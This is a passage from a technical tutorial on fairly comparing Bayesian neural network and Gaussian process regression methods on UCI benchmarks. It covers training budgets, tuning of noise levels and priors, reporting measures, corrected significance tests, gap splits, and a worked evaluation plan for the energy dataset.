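Hernández-Lobato and Adams limited every method to 40 passes through the training data because they compared running times as well as accuracy. Later authors trained their own methods to convergence but copied the older methods' scores from time-limited experiments. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, showed how this unfair comparison spread. Louizos and Welling compared their converged networks with dropout networks whose training time had been limited. Sun and colleagues, and separately Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, then compared their own methods only with Louizos and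 Welling's.

Mukhoti and colleagues retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes on nine of the ten datasets, keeping the original network sizes. In a second version, they also searched over pairs of noise precision and dropout rate, using 20% of the training data for validation. The table shows log likelihoods on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Dropout, time-limited | Dropout, converged | Dropout, tuned | Louizos and Welling | Sun and colleagues |
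|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.54 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.97 | −2.93 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.21 | −1.06 | −1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Naval | 3.80 | 3.91 | 4.45 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.64 |

On the energy dataset, dropout's RMSE fell from 1.66 to 1.08 with longer training and to 0.54 with tuning. Louizos and Welling's method had a higher log likelihood than time-limited dropout on five of the nine datasets and tied on one, but it beat tuned dropout on only two. Tuned dropout also beat Ghosh and Doshi-Velez's method on eight datasets, though Sun and colleagues' matrix version of PBP still beat tuned dropout on five. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that papers had wrongly claimed state-of-the-art results for several methods.

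Their own comparison isn't fully matched either, because they ran a new search only for dropout and copied its rivals' scores. They also describe the old budget as 40 passes, while Gal and Ghahramani report 400 for dropout's final training run. Both are far below 4,000. Tuning did not fix dropout's error bars. With an RMSE of 0.54 on the energy dataset, a constant error bar could have scored −0.80, but tuned dropout scored only −1.21.

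Some later papers use retuned scores for only some of the methods they compare. For example, *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses the retuned dropout scores "for a more fair comparison" but copies the results for deep ensembles and two other methods from their original papers.

Giving each model the same number of search trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. Van der Lende and colleagues gave each of their models 20 trials but fixed training on the protein dataset at 20 passes, which may partly explain the weak scores on that dataset.

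Training budgets are also still sometimes unequal. *Denoising Implicit Variational Inference* (2026) trains one competing method for 100,000 iterations, following that method's published settings, and all other methods for 10,000. The extra iterations do not favour the paper's own method, but readers cannot tell from the results which method is best for a given amount of computation.

A workable rule is to give every method the same time on the same hardware, including time for hyperparameter search, and to check that its validation score has stopped improving. If some methods need much more time, researchers can report scores at several time limits. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* plots each method's average rank against its computation per training step and per prediction, measured on one processor core.

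### 5. Tune the noise level and the prior

When the question is which method predicts best, every method needs a well-chosen noise level and prior. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, trained networks with 750 combinations of settings on each of two simulated functions. On the function with two inputs, the learning rate alone explained 13% of the variation in RMSE under ordinary VI, but 81% when its interactions with other settings were included. For the standard deviation of the prior, the figures were 5% and 61%. Tuning one setting at a time would therefore miss most of the effect.

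The best prior also depended on the data. On average, a prior standard deviation near 1 worked best for one function, while a value near 0.3, the lowest tested, worked best for the other. A prior tuned on one dataset is therefore not a safe default for another.

HMC's hyperparameters need tuning as much as those of the approximate methods do. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tunes HMC's prior precision between 0.1 and 10 and its noise precision between 10 and 500, along with the sampler's settings.

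To compare how closely each method approximates the posterior, the researcher should choose one prior and one noise level and use them for every method. Changing either one changes the posterior, so HMC with a separately tuned prior can't serve as a reference for the other methods.

That shared prior should allow only reasonable functions. Foong and colleagues warn that if every weight in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has an independent standard Gaussian prior, the function's prior standard deviation at the origin is about 1,000, while the targets have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer prevents this. PBP achieves the same effect by dividing by $\sqrt{n}$.

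The search must not use the test set. Eve and colleagues treat the search, early stopping and the choice among several runs as parts of the method, so all three must use only training data. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* breaks this rule by setting the noise variance to the mean squared error on the test set, which amounts to choosing the best constant error bar in hindsight. This matters little when the paper compares versions of the Laplace approximation that share this variance, but its log likelihoods are not comparable with those in other papers.

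### 6. Report several measures

A useful comparison reports at least RMSE, log likelihood, the difference from the constant-bar benchmark, 95% coverage and CRPS. It should also state the unit of the target, whether the score comes from a single Gaussian or a mixture, and whether the figures after ± are standard errors or standard deviations.

The setting that gives the most accurate predictions may not give the best uncertainty estimates. On one of Koermer and Klein's functions, one divergence gave the lowest RMSE and another gave the best interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and values that fall outside them.

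A results table should list the number of failed runs in its own column, alongside the mean and median scores, because a few failures can lower the mean of a model that usually does better. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the ratings of written reviews. XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in about 70% to 85% of comparisons on a single split, but BERT had a slightly higher mean score because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn. A deep GP that occasionally collapses can produce the same pattern.

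### 7. Test the differences

All methods should use the same splits, so that the user can compute the difference d between two methods on each split. An ordinary paired t-test on these differences treats the splits as independent, which makes the standard error too small. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s_d^2}}.$$

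Here $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences, and the t distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 splits into 90% training and 10% test data, the term in brackets increases from 0.05 to 0.161, so the standard error is 1.8 times larger.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which two methods differ by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.000055, and the corrected test gives 0.091.

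On Boston, PBP's log likelihood of −2.57 has a published standard error of 0.09. The same correction raises this error to 0.16, which is larger than the 0.11-nat gap between PBP and time-limited dropout. A paired test might still detect the difference, but it requires the scores for each split.

The corrected test is approximate. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows, for a related problem, that the ordinary test understates the variance whenever the splits are positively correlated, while the correction can overstate it. Eve and colleagues likewise found that extra splits reduced noise by more than the correction's assumption implies. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Still, *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study of brain scans, uses the corrected test and cites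 a 2004 comparison by Bouckaert and Frank that recommended it for giving the most replicable results.

Testing several comparisons together requires a further adjustment. Holm's procedure sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applies it to 20 corrected tests on four datasets. It does not pool the datasets into one estimate, because repeated splits of a fixed dataset do not measure how results vary between datasets.

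### 8. Test away from the training data

A random split draws its test cases from the same regions as the training cases, so it cannot show whether the error bars widen where data are missing. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) designed "gap splits" to test this. They made one split per feature by sorting the cases by that feature, training on the outer two thirds and testing on the middle third.

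The comparison used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on nine UCI datasets. The scores in the table are log likelihoods. The single network uses only the most probable weights and a learned noise level. Linearised Laplace fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix around those weights and treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights in that region.

| Method | Naval, random splits | Naval, gap splits | Energy, random splits | Energy, gap splits |
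|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field VI, ReLU | 6.04 | −1,961.52 | −0.75 | −42.43 |
| Mean-field VI, tanh | 5.79 | −385.33 | −0.82 | −100.16 |
| Single network, tanh | 5.48 | −260.25 | −1.12 | −104.53 |
| VI with all covariances, tanh | 3.37 | 2.18 | −1.76 | −9.22 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | 6.40 | −15.66 | −0.82 | −6.49 |

Mean-field VI looks excellent on the random splits but fails on naval's gap splits, where its ReLU version has errors about 60 times its predicted standard deviation and its tanh version does no better than a single network. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) later found the same failure on naval. On the gap splits of the other seven datasets, mean-field VI and linearised Laplace performed about equally well.

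The fairest comparison here is between the tanh rows, which differ by 370 nats. The paper's headline comparison, −1,961.52 against −15.66, is between ReLU units and tanh units, so both the model and the inference method change.

A fair comparison needs both ordinary and gap splits. VI with all covariances has the best naval gap score in the table but fits ordinary test data about three nats worse than linearised Laplace. The average gap scores on the energy dataset are also unstable. The single network's average has a standard error of 62 nats, so a few of the eight splits must account for most of the loss. The scores for individual gap splits are therefore more informative than the mean.

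In their later paper, Foong and colleagues proved that the failure is unavoidable for some networks, including those that PBP trains. Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussian weights, and two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. For any point r on that line that is closer to the origin than both,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

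With standardised features, the origin is the centre of the data. If the function's variance is 0.01 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.02 between them, however far apart they are. A better optimiser or prior cannot change this limit. With dropout that is not applied to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

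The main reason is easy to see if the first layer's weights are fixed. The output variance is then

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $h_i$ are the hidden outputs and $v_i$ the output weights. Each squared ReLU is convex in x, and so is their sum. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, which would allow the variance to rise in a gap and fall again on the other side.

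A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that such networks can match any continuous mean and variance function, even with independent weights. But mean-field VI did not reach these solutions, and it moved away from them even when training started there, so the objective explains at least part of the failure.

The same weakness can make active learning worse than choosing cases at random. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled naval cases and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the largest predictive variance. Mean-field VI with one hidden layer ended with an RMSE of 0.94, hardly better than always predicting the average, compared with 0.15 when the cases were chosen at random. For the infinite-width GP, active selection reduced the RMSE to 0.04, from 0.12 with random selection. Active selection had also not helped PBP on the naval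 data in 2015.

These experiments include neither PBP nor a deep GP. The theorem covers PBP with one hidden layer, but how deep GPs behave on these gap splits is an open question that a new comparison can help answer.

### A worked plan for one dataset

Suppose a user wants to know whether PBP, a two-layer deep GP or an ensemble of five networks predicts best on the energy dataset, which has 768 simulated buildings and eight features. The user first draws 20 random splits, each with 691 buildings for training and 77 for testing, and then makes the eight gap splits, each with 512 for training and 256 for testing.

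| Method | Fixed | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| PBP | Its own updates for the noise and the prior | 1 or 2 hidden layers, 50 or 100 units, 10 to 100 passes |
| Deep GP, trained by VI | Two layers, whitening, small starting covariances | 2 to 8 hidden units, 50 to 200 inducing points, learning rate, starting noise |
| Ensemble | Five networks, each predicting a mean and a variance | 1 or 2 hidden layers, learning rate, weight decay, number of passes |

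Two controls make the result easier to interpret. An exact GP, which is quick to fit to 691 points, shows whether the second GP layer helps. An ensemble with a constant noise level shows how much of the ordinary ensemble's score comes from letting the noise vary with the input, which PBP cannot do.

For each split, the steps are:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data for validation.
2. Search for up to 90 minutes on one processor core, and keep the settings with the best validation log likelihood.
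3. Retrain with those settings on all the training data for up to 30 minutes.
4. Score the test set once.

Running the three methods and the second ensemble on 28 splits, with a limit of two hours per run, takes at most 224 core-hours, or 28 hours on eight cores. The exact GP adds little to this total. The published scores in the results table come from earlier experiments with different splits and compute limits, so they are only a rough check.

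| Method | Published RMSE; log likelihood | RMSE | Log likelihood | Minus benchmark | 95% coverage | CRPS | Gap splits: median; worst | Failed runs | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP | 1.80; −2.04 | | | | | | | | |
| Deep GP | about 0.48; −0.73 | | | | | | | | |
| Ensemble | 2.09; −1.38 | | | | | | | | |
| Ensemble, constant noise | – | | | | | | | | |
| Exact GP | – | | | | | | | | |

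With 20 random splits, a mean difference is significant at the 5% level under the corrected test only if it exceeds 0.84 times the standard deviation of the split-level differences. If that standard deviation is 0.2 nats, the threshold is 0.17 nats, compared with 0.09 under the ordinary test. The three main comparisons also need Holm's adjustment, which raises the threshold for the first one tested. The gap splits are not random samples, so it is better to list their scores than to test them.

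A user who also wants to know how good PBP's posterior is can compare it with HMC, which is feasible here because a network with eight features and 50 hidden units has only 501 weights and biases. HMC should use the same network and priors as PBP, and the overconfidence ratio should be computed both near the training data and in the gaps between them.

Several signs suggest that something has gone wrong:

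- The deep GP scores below the exact GP, or its noise variance is close to the variance of the targets. Training has probably failed or collapsed, and different starting values may help.
- A method scores far below its published result. It may have had too little training or too narrow a search.
- An RMSE is several times lower than any published one. Test data may have leaked into training, or the units may be wrong.
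- The log likelihood is more than about 0.1 nats below the constant-bar benchmark, computed split by split. The error bars are badly scaled.
- PBP's coverage keeps falling as the number of passes grows. Repeated counting of the data is shrinking its variances.
- The best settings lie at the edge of the search range, or the validation score is still rising when the time runs out.
- The five networks agree as closely in the gaps as they do near the training data. Their spread then gives no warning of missing data.
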